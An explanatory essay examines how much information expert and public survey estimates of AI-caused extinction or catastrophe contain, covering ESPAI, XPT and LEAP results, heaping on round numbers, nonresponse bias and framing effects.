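# How much information expert survey estimates of AI catastrophe probability contain

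## What do the surveys ask, and what would it mean for an answer to carry information?

Since 2016, several research groups have asked AI researchers and forecasters how likely it is that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a disaster on a similar scale. The best-known answer is a median of 5%, from the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research organisation AI Impacts ran among people who had published at leading AI venues. At least half of the respondents gave 5% or more, and at least half gave 5% or less. The outcome differs between surveys, from the death of a tenth of humanity to human extinction, and the term "AI catastrophe" covers all of them.

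People in the field call such a number p(doom), short for "probability of doom". In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) calls the term "suddenly mainstream" and suggests that people who find the question too tangled "just make up a number". Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), reports that there is no scientific method for determining the odds, and that some insiders use "doom" to mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation. If so, it is not obvious what a median of a thousand such numbers measures. It might record what AI researchers believe and still contain no evidence about the danger itself. To find out, we first need to look at the questions the respondents were given.

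### The three surveys

For ESPAI 2023, AI Impacts collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at any of six venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR) and wrote to 20,066 of them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses, 15% of the working addresses. The invitation described the topic only vaguely, to avoid disproportionately attracting people with strong views on AI risk, and offered $50 for participating.

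Nearly all respondents (2,704) answered a general question in which they assumed that machines will at some point be able to do every task, without help, better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5%.

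Each respondent also received one of three direct questions at random. The most common version, with 1,321 answers, asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent ..." of humanity. The second, with 661 answers, asked about a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third, with 655 answers, repeated the first and added "within the next 100 years". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists the medians as 5%, 10% and 5%, respectively. Only the third version has a deadline, and all three leave the respondent to decide what counts as disempowerment. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but the journal version of Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) gives no results from it.

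The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) involved far fewer people but took much more of their time. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. Some were experts in fields relevant to threats to humanity, and the rest were superforecasters, people who had forecast unusually accurately in earlier tournaments, though over horizons of two years or less. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biology, argued with one another, and could earn bonuses for persuasive reasoning, but few changed their minds.

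The tournament asked participants how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues count 88 superforecasters who answered, with a median of 0.38%. The AI experts' median was 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49% to 10%, which is wide because the group was small. The experts were also not a representative sample of their professions. Readers commenting on the announcement cite figures from the full report that about 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also cite dropout rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters.

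The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, began in 2025 and surveys the same people in repeated waves, with new questions each time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, included the catastrophe question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines the outcome as AI directly causing the deaths, within a five-year period, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. The experts' median probabilities, repeated in the Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Panelists also answered for two hypothetical worlds, giving a median for 2100 of 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant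 in 2030, and 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Horizon | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023, version 1 | 1,321 AI authors | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from AI advances | None | 5% |
| ESPAI 2023, version 2 | 661 AI authors | The same, from human inability to control AI | None | 10% |
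| ESPAI 2023, version 3 | 655 AI authors | As in version 1 | 100 years | 5% |
| XPT 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT 2022 | AI experts | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| LEAP, wave 9 (2026) | Expert panel | Death of more than 10% of people within five years, caused by AI | 2100 | 5% |

ESPAI and LEAP both produced a 5%, but for different events, so the second figure does not confirm the first. Neither event contains the other. If machines permanently took every important decision out of human hands and nobody died, that would count only in ESPAI. A disaster that killed a fifth of humanity and left the rest to rebuild would count only in LEAP.

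### What "5%" means

A one-in-six probability for a die means that, over thousands of rolls, each number comes up about a sixth of the time. Human extinction can happen at most once, so we can't measure its probability by counting how often it happens. Respondents therefore report a *subjective probability*, a degree of belief on a scale from 0% (certain not to happen) to 100% (certain to happen).

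A person's subjective probability of catastrophe is 5% if they find catastrophe exactly as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 5 of them red. If drawing red seems more likely, their probability is below 5%, and one can remove red balls until the two seem equally likely. Few respondents do anything like this before giving a number. Surveys also can't pay them for accuracy about extinction in the usual way, because no one would be alive to be paid if it happened. The XPT's organisers partly got around this by also paying participants for good forecasts of what other participants would forecast, which rewards knowledge of opinion and only indirectly knowledge of the world.

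*Odds* express the same belief as a ratio, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not: p / (1 − p). A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 10% is 1 to 9, and 5% is 1 to 19. Odds make differences between small probabilities easier to see. The XPT superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are less than three percentage points apart, but their odds, about 1 to 262 and 1 to 32, differ by a factor of eight. The same gap in the middle of the scale, from 50% to 52.62%, changes the odds by a factor of only 1.1. A probability of 0% is odds of zero and 100% is infinite odds, so no finite amount of evidence could change the mind of someone who meant either answer literally.

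The choice of average matters as well. The *median* is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the *mean* is their sum divided by their number. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 17.6%. If the highest answer rises to 90%, the mean rises to 23.6% but the median stays the same. Answers to the first ESPAI question have a similar shape, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Grace and colleagues also report an interquartile range of 19 points, which is the gap between the answers one quarter and three quarters of the way up the ordered list. The lower of those two answers must be between 0% and 5%, so the upper one is between 19% and 24%. The median alone doesn't show that about a quarter of these researchers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at roughly one in five or higher.

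### Information about a belief and information about the world

Suppose a researcher answers a survey by putting the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10%. We can ask whether this is a settled opinion, which people who study measurement call reliability, and whether it is accurate, which they call validity.

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in answers that would reappear if the same people answered again. Think of each answer as a stable part, the value the person would give on average over many askings, plus a fluctuation that depends on mood, on the previous question, or on nothing much. Then

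reliability = variance of the stable parts / (variance of the stable parts + variance of the fluctuations).

The answers to the first ESPAI question had a standard deviation of 23 points, so the total variance was 529. If a typical person's answers would vary with a standard deviation of 10 points when the question was repeated (a variance of 100), reliability is 429/529, or 0.81. If that standard deviation is 20 points, reliability is 129/529, or 0.24, and most of the disagreement among researchers would be noise. We can't tell these cases apart from the survey data, because each person answered the question only once.

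Stable group averages don't show that individual answers are reliable. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the mean on the first direct question barely moved between the last two rounds, from 15.7% to 16.2%. But if everyone drew an answer at random from the same distribution each year, the median and mean would be just as steady, even though the individual answers would have zero reliability.

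Learning how individuals' answers change requires surveying the same people again. LEAP did this with a question about the size of AI's impact on society by 2040, rather than the probability of catastrophe, using a scale of technologies that runs up to 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters nine months apart. It found that 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. This suggests that people were not answering at random, but it is a weak test. The experts' average was close to 8 both times, and one point on that scale is the difference between a "technology of the decade" such as the credit card and a "technology of the century" such as electricity. AI also advanced during those nine months, so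 some of the movement will be sensible revision and some will be noise, and the published shares do not separate the two.

*Validity* is the degree to which answers track what they are about, in this case the actual risk. Highly reliable answers can still lack validity. Suppose respondents each reported the number of their birth month as a percentage, so that someone born in May answered 5% and someone born in November 11%. They would give the same answers again next year, making the survey perfectly reliable, but their answers would have no connection with AI. More realistically, a researcher might have once read that experts say 5%, adopted the figure, and repeated it ever since.

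A doctor can check a new thermometer by seeing whether it gives higher readings for hotter patients. Surveys on AI catastrophe cannot be checked this way, because all the respondents are estimating the same risk. When one answers 1% and another 40% to an identical question, they differ in evidence, in judgement, or in how they understood the question. Stable disagreement therefore counts against validity, since it means that many people are persistently far from the right figure. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the wide spread of answers in their own data limits how many respondents can be close to the truth. They also note that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate. This requires the errors to be largely independent and to fall on both sides of the truth. Shared errors do not cancel however many people answer, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic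 Risks* raised an early complaint of this kind, that the framing of the question tilted the results.

A large sample therefore gives a precise estimate of what experts believe. With 1,321 answers and a standard deviation of 23 points, the standard error of the ESPAI mean is 23/√1,321, or about 0.6 points. If those who replied resemble those who did not, AI Impacts knows the field's average opinion to within a point or so. But that opinion could differ from the actual risk by any amount, and surveying another thousand people would not show by how much.

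The survey organisers mostly accept this. Grace and colleagues warn that experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth", which is a concern about validity in the sense used above. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* went further and asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about their worries instead of asking for probabilities. It valued the replies for what they reveal about risk perceptions, not for their predictive power.

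### How much an answer could contain

One can also set a ceiling on the content of an answer without knowing anything about its reliability or validity. The tool is *entropy*, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. If a share p₁ of respondents give one answer, p₂ another, and so on, the entropy of the answers is

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

and its unit is the bit, the content of one yes-or-no reply when both replies are equally likely. A rare answer is more informative when it comes, hence the 1/p, but it comes less often, hence the p in front.

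In an invented example, respondents use only seven different percentages, with shares of 15, 15, 20, 20, 10, 10 and 10%. Each answer with a 20% share contributes 0.20 × 2.32 = 0.46 bits, each with 15% contributes 0.41, and each with 10% contributes 0.33. The total entropy is about 2.7 bits, a little less than if the seven answers were equally popular. If respondents instead used all 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 equally often, the entropy would be log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits, which is about four more than in the example. Real answers resemble the example to the extent that they cluster on a few round numbers.

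Given the overall pattern of answers, one person's reply can convey at most 2.7 bits about anything, whether the person's belief or the state of the world, and it may convey far less. The birth-month respondents produce about 3.6 bits each, more than the seven-answer group, but all of it concerns their birthdays. A panel whose members all answered 5% could still be right, even though its entropy would be zero because no reply would distinguish its author from the rest.

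The maximum information an answer can carry about the world is even lower. The catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and for someone who initially gives it a 5% probability, the entropy of the outcome is 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) + 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95), or about 0.29 bits. Even a perfect oracle could give this person no more information than that about the outcome, on average.

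## How many answers are round numbers or extremes?

A single answer can convey less information when respondents use fewer distinct numbers. In surveys about AI catastrophe, many answers pile up on a few round numbers, which survey researchers call *heaping*. Many are also *focal answers* of 0%, 50% or 100%, which may not reflect a considered probability.

### The ESPAI answers

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used the 1,321 answers to the most common direct question in ESPAI 2023 as a human baseline for the answers of 241 language models. The researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%.

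At least 66 of the 1,321 researchers (one twentieth) gave 0% or a number that rounds to it, and about as many gave 70% or more. The high group contributes at least 0.05 × 70 = 3.5 of the 16.2 points in the mean, or more than a fifth.

In their main results, Grace and colleagues report averages, spreads and the share of respondents who answered 10% or more, but not how many answered exactly 1%, 5%, 20% or 50%. Anyone can count these from the anonymised answers, which are online. Even without a count, we can infer a good deal from the reported statistics.

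| ESPAI 2023 question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| From AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

In the first row, at least half of the respondents gave 5% or less and 47% gave 10% or more, so at most about 3% gave an answer in between, such as 7% or 8%. More AI researchers than that probably hold beliefs between 5% and 10% but report 5% or 10% instead.

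According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey, the 45th percentile of the answers on extinction is 5%, the same as the median. At least one respondent in twenty must therefore have answered exactly 5%, and probably many more did.

The interquartile ranges also suggest that respondents favored round numbers. For the three direct questions, the ranges are 19, 29 and 19.9 percentage points. The lower and upper quartiles are most likely 1% and 20%, 1% and 30%, and 0.1% and 20%, which are all popular answers. If so, about a quarter of the respondents to the first question gave 1% or less.

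Grace and colleagues report that 58% of respondents to the question about "extremely bad" outcomes gave at least 5%, 38% gave at least 10%, and one in ten gave at least 25%. So a fifth, more than 500 people, gave at least 5% but less than 10%. If answers between 5% and 10% are as rare here as in the first direct question, nearly all of these people wrote exactly 5%.

The one direct count of zeros comes from the previous round. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) reported that 25% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%, while 48% put it at 10% or more. Only about a quarter gave an answer between 0% and 10%. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes probably encouraged zeros. Someone who thought extinction had a one-in-a-million chance would have had to enter 0.0001% and lower another answer to keep the total at 100%. A 0% may mean "impossible",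 "too small to bother with" or "I don't know how to answer this", and a count can't distinguish these.

The share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 50% rose from 3% in the first round (2016) to 9% in the second (2022), according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023).

Some extreme answers may be mistakes. When ESPAI 2023 asked how much AI progress the world would have lost over the past decade with only half as much funding, research effort or other inputs, Grace and colleagues saw many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspected that people had misunderstood the question. On the questions about when AI will reach various milestones, 206 of 2,752 respondents (about 7%) gave probabilities that fell as the deadline moved further away, even though a later deadline can't make a milestone less likely to be met.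 The group that put the probability of extinction at 70% or more is smaller than this one, so even a modest rate of error could account for a good part of it, though these inconsistencies don't show that anyone misread the extinction question.

### Why the median keeps landing on 5%

When answers heap on a few round numbers, the median can stay the same after many people change their answers, or jump after only a few do. Suppose 101 people answer a survey, of whom 30 say 1%, 23 say 5% and 48 say 10%. The median is the 51st answer in order, which is 5%. If 20 of the 23 people at 5% switch to 1%, there are 50 answers of 1% and the median is still 5%. If instead just three of the 23 switch to 10%, the 51st answer becomes 10% and the median doubles.

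This matters for the best-known ESPAI result, the median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2022, 48% of the 559 respondents gave 10% or more. If about a dozen others had done the same, the median would have doubled to 10%.

Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents giving 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The median was 5% in both years, but in 2022 it would have risen to 10% if about 2% of respondents had switched from a lower answer to 10%. In 2023 about 12% would have had to switch. Part of the change could come from the four publication venues that AI Impacts added in 2023, though Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the original two venues answered much like the rest.

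The recurring 5% median therefore means only that the middle respondent's belief stayed within the range that people report as 5%, perhaps 3% to 7%. Opinion could have shifted within that range. The median isn't always 5%, but was 2% when other researchers asked 524 machine-learning authors a similar question in 2019.

A jump between heaps also helps to explain an inconsistency in the answers to the direct questions. Extinction from human inability to control AI cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, because the second includes the first. Yet in both 2022 and 2023, the median was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general. Grace suggested that this might just be because different people received the two questions and the median lies close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

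The larger 2023 sample mostly supports that guess. In it, 47% of the 1,321 people asked the general question and 51% of the 661 asked about loss of control answered 10% or more. That gap is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for ruling out chance. If ten of the people asked about loss of control had answered 5% instead of 10%, their median would have dropped below 10%. If about 40 of those asked the general question had answered 10% instead of 5%, their median would have risen to 10%. The means, 16.2% and 19.4%, differ by about 2.7 standard errors, which chance would not easily produce, so the wording probably had some effect. But it raised the mean by only a fifth, and the median doubled largely because answers cluster at 5% and 10%.

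### How far apart the XPT forecasts are

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had months to think, received background material and wrote out their reasons. They also used much smaller probabilities than the ESPAI respondents, which revealed disagreement that rounding to whole percentages would hide.

Among the 88 superforecasters who forecast the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest answer above zero. A few people gave exactly zero. Extreme individuals explain only part of this range, because even the 5th and 95th percentiles of the tournament's forecasts of AI extinction risk differ by a factor of more than 100,000, which is the ratio of 10% to 0.0001%.

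The 29 AI experts' answers to the same question were less scattered. Apart from two much lower forecasts, they were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale from about one in a thousand to near certainty. On extinction by 2030, however, the experts' answers covered roughly ten orders of magnitude. The gap between the two groups' medians was also larger at shorter horizons. It was eightfold for 2100, about 36-fold for 2050 and 200-fold for 2030, where the medians were 0.02% and 0.0001%.

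Most of these differences disappear on a scale of whole percentages. Someone who believes the risk is one in a thousand and someone who believes it is one in a billion will both write 0%, or perhaps 1%, although the first thinks extinction is a million times more likely. The answers of 0% and 1% in ESPAI may therefore cover as much disagreement, measured by ratios, as the rest of the scale. This hardly affects a mean or a median, but it would greatly affect any method that combines forecasts using logarithms.

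The small numbers in the XPT can also look more exact than they are. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% may not be a number that anyone gave, because the median of 88 answers is the average of the middle two. Two rounder answers, such as 0.25% and 0.5%, would average 0.375%, which rounds to 0.38%. The 95% confidence interval, which Grace and colleagues quote as 0.10% to 0.75%, is a better guide to the median's precision.

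### Is the "fivefold" increase in LEAP real?

The ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel can show how heaping affects comparisons. Panelists answered its question about AI killing more than 10% of humanity twice, once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress.

| Expert median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
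| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as a "roughly 5x" increase in risk. That fits 2050 and 2100 but not 2030, where the ratio is 12.5.

Five of the six medians are 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%, numbers on which one would expect answers to cluster. If they do, the ratio between two medians can take only a few values. For example, if a few panelists had answered differently and moved the slow-progress median for 2100 from 2% to 1%, the increase would be tenfold, whereas a move to 5% would make it twofold. The Institute's summary gives no spread for these answers, so a reader can't tell how few changed answers would have moved each median. LEAP medians are not always so round. In the same wave, the experts' median was 62% for a much smaller event by 2050, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion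 of damage.

A separate difficulty would remain even if nobody rounded. The ratio of two medians need not resemble the ratio that a typical panelist has in mind. Imagine five panelists:

| Panelist | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 2% | 2 |
| B | 1% | 2% | 2 |
| C | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| D | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| E | 10% | 20% | 2 |

The medians are 2% and 10%, the same as in LEAP for 2100, so they differ by a factor of five. But four of the five panelists think rapid progress only doubles the risk.

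Calculating each person's ratio first and then taking the median of those ratios would avoid this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for a different comparison in the same wave, the share of all catastrophic risk that each panelist attributed to AI. The median share was 67% in the rapid world and about 30% in the slow one. A similar calculation comparing rapid with slow progress would show how large an increase the typical expert expects.

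The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. The median is higher under rapid progress at every horizon, and both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. It is fair to describe the medians as several times higher, but they aren't precise enough to support a figure like "five times".

### Do the extremes come from who chose to answer?

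About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts reached in 2023 did not take part in its survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined. If people who fear AI risk were more likely to take part than people who dismiss it, the survey would overstate the field's concern.

A 15% response rate isn't unusual for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the predicted rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. They also looked up 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and found that people working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. People in Asia replied somewhat less often than average. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a higher median probability of extinction,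 10%, so the lower response rate there would make the survey understate concern, if anything.

Dropping out partway can't have made much difference either, because 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. AI Impacts notes that the first mention of extinction was on the third page, probably after many of them had left.

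That leaves the people who never opened the survey. AI Impacts knows of a few who refused because of their opinions, and a very small informal poll suggested that such people might make up 10% of non-respondents, a figure AI Impacts thinks too high. We can work out what it would do to the median. Let *r* be the share of all contacted researchers who refuse because they put the risk at practically zero, and suppose that everyone else resembles the respondents. The true median is then the answer at this point in the respondents' ordered list:

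(0.5 − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

If 10% of non-respondents are refusers of this kind, *r* is 8.5% and the formula gives 0.45, so the true median is the respondents' 45th percentile, which is still 5%. To bring the median down to 1%, roughly the respondents' 25th percentile, *r* would have to be a third. That would mean about four in ten non-respondents stayed away because they think the risk is negligible, and the available evidence does not suggest that so many did.

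The opposite worry is that people alarmed about AI were especially likely to reply. AI Impacts accepts that safety researchers probably took part at a higher rate than others, and recalls that a handful of people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. Its main reply is that respondents who had thought "little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. Those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave 9%. Only 10.3% of respondents chose "a great deal", the option for people with a particular interest in the subject. Even if all of them were above the median and were removed, the new median would fall at about the 45th percentile of the original answers, which is also 5%.

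These arguments are a good defense of the median, but much of its stability comes from the many people who answered exactly 5%. The median did not move when the share of people answering 10% or more fell by ten points, so a moderate bias in who replied would not move it either. For the same reason, two groups with a median of 5% may have quite different opinions. Someone who has hardly considered the question and wants to give a small but respectable probability could easily choose 5% without any of the specialist's reasoning for the same number.

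A higher response rate among worried people can't explain the zeros, and if sceptics stayed away, the true share of zeros is higher than the survey found. But self-selection could have produced much of the upper tail and raised the mean, while leaving the median at 5%. If the respondents to the first direct question resembled the full sample, about 136 of them had a particular interest in the subject, which is twice the number who answered 70% or above. Without the answers of 70% or above, which make up the top twentieth, the mean would fall from 16.2% to 13.4% or less. Breaking down the full distribution of answers by how much thought people had given the subject would show whether self-selection had this effect.

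## How far do answers move when the question is put differently?

The same person may give a different number when the wording, order or answer format of a question changes but its subject does not. Psychologists call this a *framing effect*. If someone's estimate of the probability of extinction falls from 2% to one in 30 million when the question is rephrased, at least one of the two numbers is a very poor guide to what that person believes, let alone to the actual risk.

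The best way to detect a framing effect is to give two versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. The groups then differ only by chance, so a large difference in their answers must come from the question. ESPAI does this for several topics. Other evidence comes from asking the same people twice or comparing separate surveys, where more than the wording changes.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

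The largest recorded effect of changing the question comes from a survey of the public. Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates about the same risks it put to its forecasters. Their median probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. Their median for extinction from any cause was 5%.

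The institute then surveyed this sample again with a different form. The form first listed about ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then gave their own estimates by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million, lower than before by a factor of 600,000. The median for extinction from any cause was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

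The ratio between the two estimated risks hardly changed. Participants rated extinction from any cause 2.5 times as likely as extinction from AI on the first form of the question and twice as likely on the second. Two questions are weak evidence, but participants may have had a fairly steady sense of how AI compares with other dangers and almost no sense of the absolute level of risk.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the result in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said that people who want to express a low probability often don't distinguish 2% from one in 300,000. He also recalled a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%, which she apparently considered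 small.

At least three things changed between the two forms, so we can't say which moved the answers. The first is the format, since a percentage suggests a whole number between 1 and 99, while "1 in X" is familiar from lotteries and suggests a large X. The second is the list of examples, some of them extremely unlikely, which participants could use as reference points. The third is the order. Everyone answered in percentages first, so some may have taken the second form as a hint that their earlier answers were too high. Separating these effects would require randomly assigning some participants to see the examples as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and others to get the "1 in X" form without examples.

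The institute tried one variation, removing the least likely examples. Several participants then chose the lowest probability still on the list, so the examples affect at least some people's answers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these participants may be bad at judging small probabilities, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low. If they are doing the latter, neither "1 in 30 million" nor "2%" is a considered estimate.

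The lower numbers are not necessarily more accurate. We can check accuracy for events with known frequencies, and during the interview Karger asked Rodriguez how likely someone in the US is to die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, then changed this to one in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The true figure is about one in 50,000, so the example improved the estimate. That is a single guess, but Karger also had early results from a few hundred people in which some ways of asking about rare events produced more accurate answers than others.

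Public estimates also vary a good deal between surveys that don't use this format. In earlier work on Americans' expectations, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found a median of about 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. That median is more than seven times the college graduates' 2%, but the samples were different, so wording may not explain the gap.

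### Would experts' answers collapse too?

When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not yet tried the "1 in X" format on superforecasters or experts. Grace and colleagues treat the result from the public as a warning about their own survey, though they think quantitative training might make AI researchers less susceptible to the effect. AI Impacts said in its October 2025 FAQ that it knew of no other study that had found this effect.

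AI Impacts doubts that researchers who answer 5% mean something far smaller. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels they must enter a whole number would naturally enter 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if 5% meant "practically zero" while 10% and 50% were meant literally. AI Impacts accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% might stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but replacing those with smaller numbers would not change the median.

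The argument about whole numbers fits the public data badly. The college graduates' median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. This doesn't prove that any one person made that exact change, because most of those who changed their answers may have started below 5%. Still, the drop is so large that many participants must have started with a percentage far above what they later wrote.

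AI Impacts also argues that if examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about AI risk would give lower numbers, since they would already have come across such examples. Instead, they give somewhat higher ones. But people who find the danger plausible are more likely to keep thinking about it, which weakens this evidence.

I expect a smaller effect among experts, mainly because of the XPT superforecasters. They were used to small probabilities, and their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so a percentage scale didn't stop them from giving tiny numbers. Yet their median for 2100 was 0.38%, more than 100,000 times the public's 1 in 30 million. A smaller effect could still be large. If the new format lowered researchers' answers by a factor of only 100, a median of 5% would become 0.05%.

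### A more specific danger gets a higher number

ESPAI randomly assigned AI researchers to different versions of its direct questions. Those asked about loss of control gave higher probabilities than those asked about AI advances in general, although the second event includes the first. The means were 19.4% and 16.2% in 2023, and Grace and colleagues found 20.5% and 15.7% in the smaller 2022 round. The average difference, weighted by each round's precision, is about 3.5 points. That is a little over three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

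*Support theory*, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, offers an explanation. In this theory people judge descriptions of events, and a description has more "support" the more evidence and examples it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where *s* is the support for each description. Spelling out a possibility tends to raise its support, because people think of cases that a general description leaves out.

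The following values are invented to roughly reproduce the ESPAI means. If "AI advances cause extinction" has a support of 1 and "they don't" has a support of 5, the judged probability is 1/6, or 17%. If mentioning loss of control makes the danger easier to picture and raises its support to 1.2, the probability becomes 1.2/6.2, or 19%, even though the event is narrower. The theory allows this but doesn't require it. It usually predicts only that the probabilities of an event's parts, judged separately, add up to more than the probability of the whole.

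The third version of the question fits this account. It added a 100-year deadline, which narrows the event without making it more vivid. A narrower event can't be more probable, so the mean should fall if it changes, and it fell to 14.4%.

Another possible explanation is that some respondents, asked about "human inability to control" AI causing extinction, took the inability for granted and estimated how likely extinction would then be. That probability can be higher than the overall risk without contradiction. The published answers aren't enough to distinguish this misreading from the effect of vivid detail.

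### One outcome alone, or one of five

A larger difference appears between two questions that most ESPAI respondents answered in the same sitting. Respondents gave the "extremely bad" outcome 9% on average when they divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence. The mean was between 14.4% and 19.4%, depending on the version of the question, when they were asked only about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Most people would count permanent disempowerment as extremely bad, so the first figure should be at least as high as the second.

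Grace and colleagues describe the answers to these questions as close, which is true of the medians but not the means. Support theory would predict the gap, because the direct question groups everything other than catastrophe into a single vague alternative, while the five-way question lists the good and neutral outcomes separately, so respondents have to give each some thought. If this doubles the support for the alternatives in the example above from 5 to 10, the probability of catastrophe falls from 1/6 (17%) to 1/11 (9%).

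Question order may also have contributed, because the direct question came at the end of the survey, after respondents had spent a quarter of an hour on the future of AI, including its risks. The two questions also differ slightly in substance, since only the five-way one assumes that machines will eventually outperform humans at everything.

### Years or probabilities, tasks or occupations

The largest framing effects among AI researchers are in forecasts of when AI will reach certain abilities. Some respondents gave the probability that machines would outperform humans at every task within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. Others gave the number of years until that probability reached fixed levels of 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues found that the probability reached 50% after 34 years when the periods were fixed and after 17 years when the probabilities were fixed, although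 both formats should lead to the same forecast.

Earlier rounds had the same pattern. AI Impacts doesn't know which format is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight, and its headline date of 2047 is a compromise between two quite different forecasts. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) compared the two formats on other topics with 1,147 people recruited online, who later answered some of their questions again in the opposite format. The fixed-probability format produced more reliable forecasts. This is a reason to prefer it, but consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate.

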